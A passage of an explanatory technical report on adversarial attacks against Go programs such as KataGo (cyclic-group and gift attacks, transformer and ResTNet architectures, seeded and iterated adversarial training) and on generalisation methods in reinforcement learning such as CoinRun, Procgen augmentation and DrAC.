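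The researchers conclude that adding a few more layers to the 16-layer transformer would not help. If it failed because 16 layers were too few to trace a large ring, it should have done better on small boards, where rings are shorter. But the retrained adversary still beat it on boards as small as 13 by 13, and the researchers built a ring position on an 11 by 11 board that the transformer misjudged at 512 visits. They leave open whether a much deeper transformer, or some other architecture, would solve the problem.

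The team had previously tried a smaller change, training convolutional networks with larger kernels so that each layer combined a wider patch of the board. This did not help, but the trial was informal, and the networks learned from old KataGo games instead of playing their own. Networks with larger kernels may also still give more weight to nearby points.

The transformer's one loss to a professional points towards the training data as a source of the error. The transformer fell behind in a complicated corner opening called the flying dagger, which had troubled earlier Go programs. KataGo's developer had addressed this weakness by training KataGo on hand-made positions, which *Vision transformer* notes were not included in the transformer's training. So at least two known weaknesses of convolutional programs reappeared in a network without convolution.

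In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes another shortcut that could mislead either kind of network. An eye is false if the opponent can threaten the stones around it and force its owner to fill it in. Players usually judge that an eye is probably false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. But if the group forms a loop, the stones on either side of the eye may also be connected around the loop, so the opponent cannot cut them apart. A group with two apparently false eyes can then live, in a shape players call a two-headed dragon.

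The shortcut uses only the eye and the eight points around it, and it is right in almost every game. It would be easy to learn with either convolution or self-attention. Wu says that people are still not entirely sure why networks misjudge rings, and he offers the shortcut as an example of a rule that works on ordinary groups but fails on rings. If rules like this one are behind the error, an architecture that can use information from across the board will not remove it unless training rewards the network for using that information.

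### Mixing the two kinds of layer

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced ResTNet in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. The network alternates between convolutional blocks, which pick up local patterns, and transformer blocks, which relate distant points to each other. They gave every point on the board its own token because neighbouring points in Go can differ greatly in importance.

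They first compared arrangements of six blocks on a 9 by 9 board. Each network trained by self-play and then played 2,000 games against four KataGo networks, with two seconds per move. The all-convolution network won 54.6% of its games and the all-transformer network 39.9%. The best arrangement, two convolutional blocks and then one transformer block, repeated once, won 60.8%. Arrangements that started with a transformer block did badly, perhaps because the network needs to recognise local shapes before it can usefully relate them.

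Speed explains part of the difference. The all-transformer network took 8.1 milliseconds to evaluate a position, compared with 3.1 for the all-convolution network, so the all-transformer network could examine far fewer positions in two seconds. The best mixed network was also slower than the all-convolution network, at 4.6 milliseconds, but won more games.

For the full 19 by 19 board, the researchers trained two networks of ten blocks each. One had only convolutional blocks, and the other had three transformer blocks among seven convolutional ones. To save computing, they used no self-play at this size and trained both networks on the same million games by strong human players, ranked 7 to 9 dan on the Go server Tygem.

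| Test on the 19 by 19 board | All convolution | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Games won against four KataGo networks | 53.6% | 60.9% |
| Mean squared error in judging rings | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Ring positions in which the adversary's attack succeeded | 70.44% | 23.91% |
| Ladders judged correctly | 59.15% | 80.01% |

The ring tests used 24 games published by Wang and colleagues in which their adversary trapped KataGo. In the first test, each network predicted who would own the stones in the ring at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to +1 for Black. An error of 4 means complete confidence in the wrong owner. A network that always answered 0, expressing no preference, would get an error of 1, so the mixed network's average of 1.07 is not good in itself. This average would be consistent with the network confidently recognising the danger in about three quarters of the positions, close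 to the rate at which it survived the attack, and confidently missing it in the rest.

In the second test, the networks played on from those positions against the original adversary, 30 times from each, for 720 games in all. The attack succeeded about a third as often against the mixed network. Since both networks had learned from the same games, the difference came from the architecture.

The ladder test was meant to show whether the networks' internal numbers contained information about ladders. The researchers froze each trained network and trained a small added output layer to predict from these numbers whether a group would escape. Half the ladders in the data ended in escape and half in capture, and the test counted an uncertain answer as wrong. The mixed network's 80% accuracy is a large improvement, but a careful beginner can get nearly every ladder right by following it across the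 board.

Ju and colleagues also mapped which points the transformer blocks attended to. In one position, a single point attended almost exclusively to the white stones that would survive to the end of the game, which were scattered over the whole board. The researchers displayed only selected blocks and attention heads, so the maps show that the network contained such information but not how much it relied on it.

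### How far the ResTNet result goes

The two studies seem to disagree because they tested different things. Tseng and colleagues retrained the adversary against their transformer, and its win rate went from 2.5% at 512 visits to 78% at 65,536. Ju and colleagues used only the original adversary, which had learned to beat KataGo. No one has reported retraining an adversary against the mixed network. A retrained adversary might find rings that the mixed network evaluates as badly as KataGo did.

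The starting positions also differed. The ResTNet games began with the ring already on the board, so the adversary did not have to lure its opponent into building one. The test directly measures whether a network can recognise and escape the danger, but not how often it would face that danger in a full game. The 23.91% figure therefore cannot be compared with the 2.5% of games that the pure transformer lost from an empty board.

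The networks were also small. Ten convolutional blocks contain 20 convolutional layers, barely enough to carry information from one corner of the board to the other. KataGo's 40 blocks had about four times as many layers. The transformer blocks may have helped partly by making up for a lack of depth, in which case adding them to a much larger network would help less.

Learning from human games did not prevent the error in the all-convolution network. It had learned from a million games by people who would hardly ever lose a large ring this way, and the attack still succeeded in 70% of its games, probably because dangerous rings are very rare in human games too. Ju and colleagues had no network of the same design trained by self-play, so we cannot tell whether the human games helped a little.

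This also weakens the case against self-play. The transformer made the error without convolution, and the network trained on human games made it without self-play, so neither convolution nor self-play is necessary for the error. Dangerous rings were scarce in both networks' training data. But neither group tested a network that lacked both convolution and self-play, so either one could still be enough to cause the error.

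### Biases that KataGo's developer built in by hand

A developer can also change what a network learns without replacing its main layers. In the interview with Go Magic, Wu says that DeepMind kept AlphaZero simple to show that the method worked without improvements specific to any game. This left others many easy ways to improve on it, and KataGo uses several.

For example, ordinary code works out each ladder and gives the network the answer as an input. This works because ladders follow a simple sequence and Wu knew in advance that they mattered. The inputs don't include the fate of a large ring. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also received the ladder inputs but was still vulnerable to ring attacks.

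Global pooling is a more general aid. At certain layers, the network takes the average and maximum of some of its numbers over the whole board and passes the results to every point. Wu added it because the right local move often depends on something far away, such as which player is ahead. This also happens in a ko, a fight in which players could recapture a single stone forever if the rules did not forbid immediate recapture. To win a ko, a player needs threats elsewhere on the board that the opponent has to answer, and global pooling lets a network summarise the number of such threats in one layer. Wu says global pooling made KataGo much stronger.

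But global pooling does not preserve which stones connect to which. Two positions can have the same averages even though the stones form a ring in only one of them, unless earlier layers have detected the ring. KataGo had global pooling when the adversary beat it, so some access to the whole board was not enough.

KataGo also learns to predict who will own each point at the end of the game. Wu points out that a game provides a lot of feedback about individual moves but only one final result, so a network learns slowly to judge who is winning. Predicting ownership gives the network as many as 361 more training targets per game, and these show which parts of the board decided the result. If a program unexpectedly loses a large group, the targets identify the stones it misjudged.

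In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu describes inspecting a smaller network he had built years earlier. The numbers it fed into global pooling resembled a map of each player's expected territory. If KataGo works similarly, this may help explain why one local mistake makes it so overconfident. It would count a doomed ring and the area around it as its own, and the total would show a huge lead.

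Ownership prediction gives the network more to learn from each ring it loses, but cannot make up for how rarely self-play produces such examples. All three features made KataGo a better player on average, but it still had the weakness.

### KataGo's own move to transformers

Transformers now look better suited to Go than they once did. On 29 July 2026, the KataGo project announced version 1.17.0 on its training site. It was the first official release to support transformers, and the project described the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. On 25 August the project added the first transformers to its main training run and prepared to use them for self-play. On 15 September it reported that training was going well, but that the transformers were probably still weaker than they should be because of problems in how they were trained.

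The same happened in chess, where *Chessformer* (Monroe et al., 2026) fitted a transformer to the structure of the board, with one token per square, and added more than 100 Elo points to the open-source program Leela Chess Zero. Much of the earlier Go transformer's weakness therefore came from its design and short training, so that model may be a poor guide to how a well-designed transformer would evaluate rings.

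No one appears to have published a test of KataGo's new transformers on cyclic groups. Even a good result would be hard to attribute to the architecture, because KataGo's training run has included positions with cyclic groups since December 2022. A fair test would train a convolutional network and a transformer to similar strength on the same games, then train a new adversary against each.

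## Does adding the missing positions to training remove the error?

Dangerous rings were rare in the training data of the networks that misjudged them, so an obvious remedy is to add more of them. David Wu did this for KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues tried a more intensive version. Both resulting networks beat the attacks they had trained on but still lost to newly trained adversaries, usually through another kind of ring.

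### Rotations and reflections

A Go position can be rotated three ways and reflected four ways, which makes eight versions including the original. The same rules apply to all eight, so the best move in one version corresponds to the best move in every other. Training a network on all eight gives it more examples from each game, and it does not have to learn each corner separately.

Turning or reflecting the board doesn't create rings. Neighbouring points stay next to each other, so every group keeps the same connections and the same number of liberties. A chain of stones with two loose ends still has two loose ends in all eight versions. The proportion of positions with large rings also stays the same. If 10 positions in 100,000 contain one, the enlarged set has 80 in 800,000.

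Symmetry cannot move a ring from a corner to the middle of a side, because rotations and reflections only map corners to corners. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes a case where this difference mattered. A KataGo network from May 2023 had already trained on ring positions, but a new adversary learned to beat it. This adversary built its rings in the middle of one side, while the original adversary had used a corner.

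Changing the board might produce more rings. In the Go forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, luigi suggested also training KataGo on a toroidal board, where opposite edges join and rings are more common. But such a board has no corners or sides, so it is unclear how much of what a network learned there would carry over to a standard board.

### Starting games from chosen positions

In seeded self-play, people choose the starting positions for some games. The program plays both sides from there and learns from these games as it would from any others.

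Wu was using this method to correct opening mistakes well before the ring attack. In some standard corner sequences, KataGo overlooked a good move. Such a blind spot can persist because the search rarely visits a move with a tiny probability under the policy, so it never gathers enough evidence that the move works. Starting games just after the move makes KataGo play on from there. If the results are good, the value estimate for that position rises, the search begins to choose the move, and training then raises the move's probability under the policy. In *KataGo 1.9.0 released!* (2021), Wu, writing as lightvector, asked players to send him any blind spots they knew of and said he added files of them to the training about once a month. According to Tseng and colleagues, KataGo starts 14% of its self-play games from positions that rarely come up in ordinary self-play.

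Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* (2019), a blog post about the KataGo project, describes an extreme use of the method. The project used 28 graphics processors to train KataGo for a week on a single problem from a 1713 Japanese collection. Many players consider it the hardest Go problem ever composed. It involves races between huge groups with no margin for error, and earlier programs had missed many of the key moves. About 70% of the self-play games started from positions in the problem, and the rest were ordinary games, included to preserve KataGo's general skill. KataGo received no human judgements of the positions.

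By the end, KataGo had found most of the surprising moves known to human analysts, and its evaluation changed correctly when a single liberty changed in the main fights. It also proposed new moves that would turn a three-point win for Black into a narrow win for White. But in some variations its estimates were still far too confident or not confident enough. The post left open whether there was a more general way to correct errors about large fights and unusual shapes than training on each problem separately.

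Examples of rings were scarce, because rings are rare even in professional games. In a post that luigi quoted, Wu explained that the adversary made it much easier to generate examples. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from hand-written positions based on the adversary's strategy. Wu later added other ring positions that players had found online, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

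Two months into the experiment, Wu reported that KataGo's move probabilities and value estimates had changed dramatically for many ring positions. Both were still improving with each new network, although some kinds of ring were harder to learn than others. He took this as support for his view that rings had been too rare in training, reasoning that if such a small share of seeded games could have so large an effect, dangerous rings must have been much rarer than that before.

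### How the seeded networks fared

The seeded networks learned to counter the original attack. The May 2023 network beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games even without search, and Tseng and colleagues report that the December 2023 network never lost to it. The researchers then retrained the adversary against each new KataGo network. The adversary used 600 visits per move in all the games below.

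| KataGo network | Ring adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | original | no search | 5.9% |
| May 2023 | retrained against this network | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | retrained against this network | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | retrained against networks up to this one | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | retrained against networks up to this one | 65,536 | 27% |
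| May 2024 | the one that beat the December network | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | retrained against this network | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | retrained against this network | 65,536 | 56% |

The 17.5% is based on only 40 games. In February 2024, before the result in the sixth row, Wu had added positions from the December attack to KataGo's training. This cut the December adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits from 65% to 3%, but the next adversary won 75% of its games at the same number of visits.

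The training did make KataGo harder to beat. No retrained adversary matched the original adversary's 97% win rate against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits. The adversary trained against the December network built almost the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that it had to specialise because fewer kinds of ring still worked.

The adversary that beat the May 2024 network built a larger, oblong ring. Retraining this adversary took 293 processor-days, compared with 1,098 for the attack on the December network, although the newer network had trained on more ring positions. The researchers attribute the difference to a slower training schedule in the earlier attack and to bad luck in the kind of ring it settled on. Even so, these results don't show that each new attack was harder to find than the last.

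Pelrine reproduced both attacks without computer help. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes his games against the December 2023 network. He needed more than 20 attempts to make the specialised attack work at 512 visits. It succeeded when his last threat against the ring also threatened to cut off and capture a string of stones attached to the ring, which may have drawn KataGo's search away from the danger to the ring itself. He won with the larger ring on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

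### The gift error

Tseng and colleagues also looked for different attacks by training a new adversary from an early version of the original, saved before it had learned to use rings. The new adversary won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, using an unrelated method called the gift attack because KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

The trick depends on a rule called positional superko, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position. KataGo adds a stone next to one of its own, and the adversary captures both with a single stone. KataGo would normally recapture that stone, but that would recreate the board as it stood before KataGo added its stone, so the rule forbids it. On its next move, the adversary makes a second eye for a group that should have died.

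In one game that *Positional adversarial training* describes, KataGo estimated its winning chances at 98% by move 24. It gave away the stones at move 344, and three moves later the adversary's dead group was alive. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the other side of the board at move 366 and lost. A person would not offer the stones. The gift would gain KataGo nothing even without the superko rule, and the network has an input that marks the moves the rule forbids.

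Wu found that the network's predictions for these positions, without search, did not change when he changed the superko rule. The choice of superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. Similar shapes also come up fairly often in ordinary games, where the moves were played in a different order and the gift does no harm. His best guess is that the network overgeneralised and treats the shape as harmless everywhere. If he is right, training almost never contradicted that rule, as with the ring error.

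Extra search helps much more against the gift attack, because the damage follows within two or three moves. The adversary's win rate fell steeply above 1,024 visits. Pelrine reproduced the attack against KataGo at one visit but failed at 256 and 512. The attack works only if KataGo searches enough to prefer the gift to moves elsewhere but too little to find the moves that follow, and a person can hardly control that balance.

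After Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training, the gift adversary lost all 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. However, the researchers retrained only a ring adversary against that network, so nobody knows whether a retrained gift adversary would find a variation that still works.

A network may still have the error even if an attack rarely beats it, as with the ring attack on Leela Zero. The gift adversary never beat the 2022 network, even at four visits, but Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudged the same positions.

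### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Seeding requires people to collect positions. Tseng and colleagues automated the process with iterated adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for a winning attack, the victim trains against it, and the cycle repeats. They started from the 2022 KataGo network and the original adversary and ran nine rounds.

In each round, the victim played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. It learned only from its own moves, so a self-play game provided twice as many examples of move choices as a game against the adversary, and about 90% of these examples came from self-play. In earlier trials, this mixture had quickly taught the network to resist the attack without making it much worse at ordinary Go. Once the victim stopped improving, the researchers froze it and retrained the adversary against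 it.

In every round, the new victim soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on, although it rarely reached 100%. It remained vulnerable when it used very little search.

With at least 16 visits, each victim could usually still beat all the earlier adversaries, probably because games from every previous round stayed in its training data. Attacker and defender therefore did not cycle through the same weaknesses, as they might have if each victim had forgotten old defences while learning new ones.

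But the last adversary, which no victim had trained against, won 59% of its games against the final victim when the victim used 4,096 visits, and 42% when it used 65,536. In training, the adversary had faced that victim using at most 512 visits.

The adversaries in all nine rounds attacked rings. They differed mainly in what they put inside the ring: a small living group in the first round, a very large group in the second, and groups involving kos in the seventh and eighth. The last one made a small diamond of four stones. Tseng and colleagues say that people would find these variations about equally easy to defend against, since someone who knows how to beat one almost certainly knows how to beat them all.

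The researchers also trained a new adversary against the final victim, again starting from a version saved before the original adversary had discovered rings. The new adversary never played against the intermediate victims, but it still found a ring attack. It won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

This attack used a shape called a bamboo joint, two pairs of stones separated by two empty points. If the opponent plays on one point, the owner can play on the other and stay connected. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the same website, describes a game in which the victim built several such joints into a large ring. The adversary took more than 100 moves to surround the ring and left many of its own stones open to immediate capture. At move 217 it began threatening to split the joints. The victim kept connecting them, which used up the ring's own liberties, and at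 move 223 the adversary captured the whole group, which the victim could have saved by capturing one of the exposed stones.

Another new adversary, which began its games by passing several times, won 91% of them at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. More training might still produce an attack that works against deep search, because an adversary's progress is hard to predict. The original adversary had improved little for several hundred processor-days before it suddenly found such an attack. The 42% win rate at 65,536 visits also shows that the final victim still had weaknesses that deep search did not remove.

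The final victim was an estimated 107 Elo points weaker at ordinary Go at 4,096 visits. In direct games with 4,096 visits each, the 2022 network won 66%. Tseng and colleagues accepted such a loss of strength because they were aiming for robustness, whereas Wu also had to keep KataGo strong in normal games.

### What attack and defence cost

Training a network to resist a known attack takes much less computing than finding the attack. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 processor-days, about 18 times the 282 needed to train the victims. In the first round, the victim's results stopped improving after only 14 days.

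That ratio, which seems to favour the defender, leaves out the computing used to create the victim in the first place. When everything that went into each program is counted, the last adversary needed 26% as much computing as the final victim, and the new adversary that exploited bamboo joints needed just 5%. An attacker also needs only one weakness, whereas the defender has to find them all, so most of the defender's computing goes on searching for attacks to train against.

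### Too few examples, or no general concept?

The failures have two possible explanations. The networks may have been trained on too few kinds of ring, in which case enough variety would remove the remaining errors. Or they may never form the general concept of a ring, however many examples they get, and learn each kind more or less separately.

Early in KataGo's training on rings, a poster in the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo With One Simple Trick* compared the ring attack with attacks on image classifiers, where training on one set of misleading patterns can leave a network just as vulnerable to slightly different ones. The poster was more hopeful about Go, because each attack so far had fallen into a clear category, such as early passing or cyclic groups. A program might learn these categories one at a time until no obvious ones were left. The network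 would need to learn each category only approximately, because search could work out the rest.

The later results support only part of this. Search compensated for the gaps against the gift and bamboo-joint attacks, but not against the strongest ring attacks. Nine rounds of training did not fully fix even one category.

Wu suggests that the category might be so large because the features of a ring can combine into an enormous number of situations. Rings can differ in their size, in whether they have an eye and how big it is, in whether the group inside is alive, and in how many liberties each nearby group has. There may also be a ko, or even another ring inside the ring. Self-play explores ordinary fights between large groups well enough, but too little of what the agent learns from them carries over to rings. Any one adversary probably finds one or two of the many weaknesses and then has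 no incentive to find more.

On this view, it matters how much a network learns about other rings from the ones it trains on. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of ring that it misjudges, and each round of training corrects one kind and a fraction $g$ of the others. If $g = 0$, 991 kinds are left after nine rounds. If $g = 0.3$, about 38 are left, which is still enough for an attacker to exploit. If $g = 0.9$, less than one is left after three rounds. A person who has understood why rings are dangerous would be close to this last case. The networks evidently were not, but we can't tell from nine rounds which of the first two cases they were closer to.

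Some evidence suggests that $g$ was above zero. When KataGo first trained on ring positions, the original adversary's win rate dropped sharply only after several hundred million training steps. When Wu added positions from the later attack, the later adversary's win rate dropped sooner. The earlier training may have made the new rings easier to learn, or the new positions may have been easier anyway.

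The last adversary from the nine rounds beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 66% of games at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096, without having trained against it. That network and the final victim shared some weaknesses, although the first had learned about rings from positions that people selected and the second from games against adversaries.

The victims do not seem to have had too few examples. The share of games played against an adversary in the nine rounds was 225 times the share that KataGo first started from ring positions. But each adversary kept repeating much the same attack, so the victims saw only a few kinds of ring across many games. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether more variety would work.

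Tseng and colleagues emphasise that these networks failed to represent a feature that amateurs learn easily, even with many examples in which it decided the game. This fits the second reading, but how much a learner gets from its examples also depends on its design. In Ju and colleagues' test, the network with transformer blocks resisted ring attacks better than the convolutional one trained on the same games. The results so far show that current networks generalise far less from each kind of ring than people do, but they do not rule out that enough variety in training would remove the error.

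### Proposals for more varied training

Because defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. They would start by reducing the compute needed to find attacks. One candidate method is latent adversarial training, which alters the numbers inside the network directly, so nobody has to find a sequence of moves that leads to a dangerous position.

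The researchers advise against using very small boards to save computing. Their adversaries' characteristic attacks worked only on boards of at least 11 by 11, and the bamboo-joint attack needed 15 by 15. They recommend at least 13 by 13 for anyone who lacks the computing power to work on the full board.

Another proposal is to replace ordinary self-play with a method that explores more strategies. One such method, PSRO, keeps a growing collection of strategies and trains each new one to beat a mixture of the others. DeepNash, which learned the board game Stratego, is designed to find a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Such methods might discover ring attacks during normal training and learn to resist them, but nobody has yet shown this in Go at KataGo's level.

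The researchers also suggest continuing to train a program after its release, while opponents are trying to exploit it. In the nine rounds, a victim could learn to resist a known attack in days of processor time, while finding the next attack usually took hundreds of days. A program that kept learning might therefore prevent any one attack from working for long, although it would probably lose some games to each new attack first.

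## What do regularisation and augmentation achieve outside Go?

Nobody knows how many kinds of dangerous ring exist in Go, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem a set of training positions covers. Video games with computer-generated levels are easier to study. A single number, the seed, determines each level, so researchers can train an agent on exactly 500 levels, test it on others from the same generator, and repeat the experiment with one thing changed.

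### Measuring the gap

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CoinRun to measure generalisation. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply, of which it saw about 2 million. Every agent trained for 256 million steps. They then compared how often each agent reached the coin on its training levels and on unseen levels, with no further learning. The difference between the two rates is the generalisation gap.

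They did this with a small convolutional network of three layers and with a deeper one called IMPALA.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, unseen levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 2,000 | 92.7% | 75.6% | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
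| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks were nearly perfect on those levels and failed a third of the others. With 8,000 training levels, the deeper network did almost as well on new levels as on the ones it was trained on, while the small network still did slightly worse on new levels even with 16,000. Architecture made no difference with 100 levels but a large difference with 2,000, so the deeper network's inductive bias helped only once the training levels were varied enough.

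Agents needed even more levels in other games. In a maze game where the agent saw only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99.2% of those and 87.5% of new ones. The gap disappeared with about 128,000 training mazes. A person who had solved a few dozen mazes would find new ones hardly any harder.

OpenAI later released Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels that includes a version of CoinRun. Researchers commonly train an agent on 200 levels of each game and test it on the full range.

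### Weight decay, dropout and normalisation

Cobbe and colleagues tested several forms of regularisation on the deeper network, using 500 CoinRun levels so that there was a large generalisation gap to reduce.

Weight decay, also called L2 regularisation, penalises large weights, as AlphaZero's training formula does. Here the penalty has strength $w$. It pulls every weight towards zero in proportion to its size, so a weight stays large only if it keeps helping the agent earn reward. A weight that helps the agent recognise one particular level is useful in only about one episode in 500. Weight decay noticeably narrowed the gap and worked best at $w = 10^{-4}$.

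Dropout sets the outputs of randomly chosen units to zero during training. The network therefore cannot depend on any single unit, such as one that responds to a landmark in a familiar level, because that unit will sometimes be missing. Dropping each unit with a probability of 10% worked best. Dropout helped less than weight decay. It also slowed learning, so the researchers doubled the training time for agents that used it.

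Batch normalisation rescales the numbers inside the network. For a value $x$ in a given channel, it computes

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu_B}{\sigma_B}$$

where $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B$ are the mean and standard deviation of that channel over the current batch of images. The network then applies a scale and shift that it has learned. The same image produces slightly different numbers depending on which other images are in the batch, and this noise makes exact memorisation harder. At test time, running averages replace the batch's own statistics. Cobbe and colleagues found that batch normalisation considerably improved performance on unseen levels.

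They also tried cutout, a form of data augmentation that covers random rectangles of the screen with random colours. This helped too, but combining cutout, weight decay and batch normalisation was only slightly better than using one of them, so the researchers suspect that all three address similar causes.

Randomness in the agent's behaviour helped more than any of these methods. In one version, the game sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one. In another, training gave the agent a larger bonus for keeping its action probabilities spread out. Either change probably makes a memorised sequence of moves less useful, because the agent keeps ending up in slightly different places. Combining this randomness with the other methods had little success.

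These methods all discourage memorisation without specifying which features of the game matter. This limits how well they can correct an error like the misjudging of rings, which comes from a simple, general rule that is wrong. Go programs trained with variants of AlphaZero's formula, which includes a weight penalty, still misjudged rings.

### Altering the images

Developers can use data augmentation to build in knowledge about the task. For example, if the colour of the sky is irrelevant, they can vary it at random during training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested ten ways of altering the images an agent sees, without changing the learning algorithm. When the agent saw several successive frames at once, they altered all of them in the same way so that the agent could still tell how fast things were moving.

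A random crop keeps only a randomly positioned part of the picture. Random convolution passes the picture through a small layer with random weights, which changes colours and textures but largely preserves outlines. The table shows scores on unseen levels of three Procgen games after training on 200 levels, averaged over three runs.

| Alteration | BigFish | StarPilot | Jumper |
|---|---|---|---|
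| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 6.0 |
| Random crop | 6.7 | 24.3 | 5.2 |
| Cutout (black patches) | 3.3 | 24.5 | 5.4 |
| Flip | 3.5 | 20.7 | 5.4 |
| Rotation | 1.5 | 15.7 | 5.5 |
| Random convolution | 1.2 | 11.0 | 5.2 |

In BigFish, random crops raised the score more than doubling the number of training levels did. An agent trained on 100 levels with crops scored 5.4, compared with 4.3 for one trained on 200 levels without them. No image alteration helped in Jumper with 200 levels. New Jumper levels have different layouts, and altering the image does not teach an agent to navigate them.

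The order of the augmentations changed in a modified CoinRun, where agents trained on levels with half of the visual themes and then played levels with the other half. Random convolution and colour changes helped more than crops. An augmentation seems most useful when it varies the same things that vary in the test.

Laskin and colleagues also investigated why cropping helps. A crop shifts the image and hides its edges, so they tested the two effects separately on simulated robot tasks. Nearly all the benefit came from the shift. A convolutional layer treats every position alike, but the fully connected layers that usually follow it do not, so the agent still has to learn that an object means the same thing when it moves a few pixels.

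### Why altered images can break training

Most Procgen agents learn with proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. The agent plays for a while with its current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and training then makes several updates using the same recorded play. The policy $\pi_\theta$ changes with each update, so PPO corrects for the fact that an older policy chose the recorded actions. It multiplies each action's advantage, $\hat{A}$, which is how much better the action turned out than the value estimate had predicted, by a ratio of probabilities:

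$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}\,\hat{A}(s,a)$$

The ratio is exactly 1 before the first update. Moving it below 0.8 or above 1.2 usually doesn't improve PPO's objective, which prevents any one batch of play from changing the policy too much.

Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that replacing the original images with altered ones invalidates this correction. If $f(s)$ is the altered image, the numerator becomes $\pi_\theta(a \mid f(s))$, while the denominator still uses the original image. Suppose the agent jumped with probability 0.8, but the same network would jump with probability 0.2 on the altered image. The ratio is then 0.25 before any learning. If the jump was a mistake, PPO treats the policy as already having moved far enough away from jumping, so the example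 contributes nothing to the policy update.

Using the altered image in both places is also incorrect, although it would bring the ratio back to 1. The agent chose its action after seeing the real image, so the denominator would no longer be the probability with which it chose that action.

Raileanu and colleagues found that, in three Procgen games, naive training with grey images or random convolution did much worse than training without augmentation.

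### Penalising inconsistency

Their remedy, called DrAC, leaves the PPO objective alone and uses the altered images only in two added penalties. One measures how much the policy changes when the image is altered, and the other how much the value estimate changes:

$$G_\pi = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid f(s))\big), \qquad G_V = \big(V(s) - V(f(s))\big)^2$$

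Training then maximises

$$J_{\text{DrAC}} = J_{\text{PPO}} - \alpha_r\,(G_\pi + G_V)$$

with $\alpha_r = 0.1$ in the experiments. If jumping and standing still were the only two actions in the example above, $G_\pi$ would be about 0.83. Training treats the outputs for the original image as fixed targets and changes only the outputs for the altered copy, so the agent cannot reduce the penalty by getting worse on real images. Other methods use the same kind of KL term to hold a policy near human play, whereas this one keeps a policy consistent with itself.

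Raileanu and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games, with ten runs per game. The table gives average scores over all the games, scaled so that PPO without augmentation scores 100.

| Method | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without augmentation | 100 | 100 |
| Naive augmentation, best type for each game | 109.1 | 131.3 |
| Both penalties, best type for each game | 119.6 | 138.1 |
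| Policy penalty only | 117.7 | 126.6 |
| Value penalty only | 108.2 | 115.4 |
| Both penalties, crops in every game | 112.8 | 132.7 |
| Both penalties, type chosen at random | 99.5 | 103.4 |
| Both penalties, type chosen automatically | 118.9 | 139.7 |

The choice of augmentation mattered more than the penalties. Almost all of the improvement disappeared when the augmentation was chosen at random, even with both penalties. Using both penalties beat naive augmentation by about 7 points, which is less than the standard deviation of either result, so the three games where naive training failed outright are better evidence for the penalties. The average also depends heavily on a few games. When the augmentation was chosen automatically, the median improvement on unseen levels was 18.5%, less than half the average.

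The second and third rows have an unfair advantage because they use the augmentation type that did best on each game's unseen levels. The automatic method does not need those results. During training, it repeatedly chooses the augmentation that has recently led to the highest scores, with a bonus for types it has seldom tried.

To check what the agents had learned, the researchers replaced the background of familiar images with one from another game. The background was irrelevant to the task, so the policy should have stayed the same. On a measure related to KL divergence, the policy shifted by an average of 0.25 for plain PPO, 0.19 with naive augmentation and 0.16 with the penalties and automatic choice.

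### When the altered image calls for a different action

The penalties assume that the right action is the same before and after the alteration. Raileanu and colleagues give reflection as an example where this fails. If the agent should move right in the original picture, it should move left in the mirror image. The correct requirement is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \pi(\bar{a} \mid f(s))$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the action $a$ with left and right exchanged. Go programs meet this requirement because they reflect the recommended move together with the board.

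In CoinRun, a penalty without this swap of left and right actions would train the agent to keep moving right when the coin was on its left, strengthening the rule that made it ignore a moved coin. But the harm depends on the game. Flipping was the best augmentation for the Procgen game BossFight, perhaps because decisions such as when to shoot depend little on left and right.

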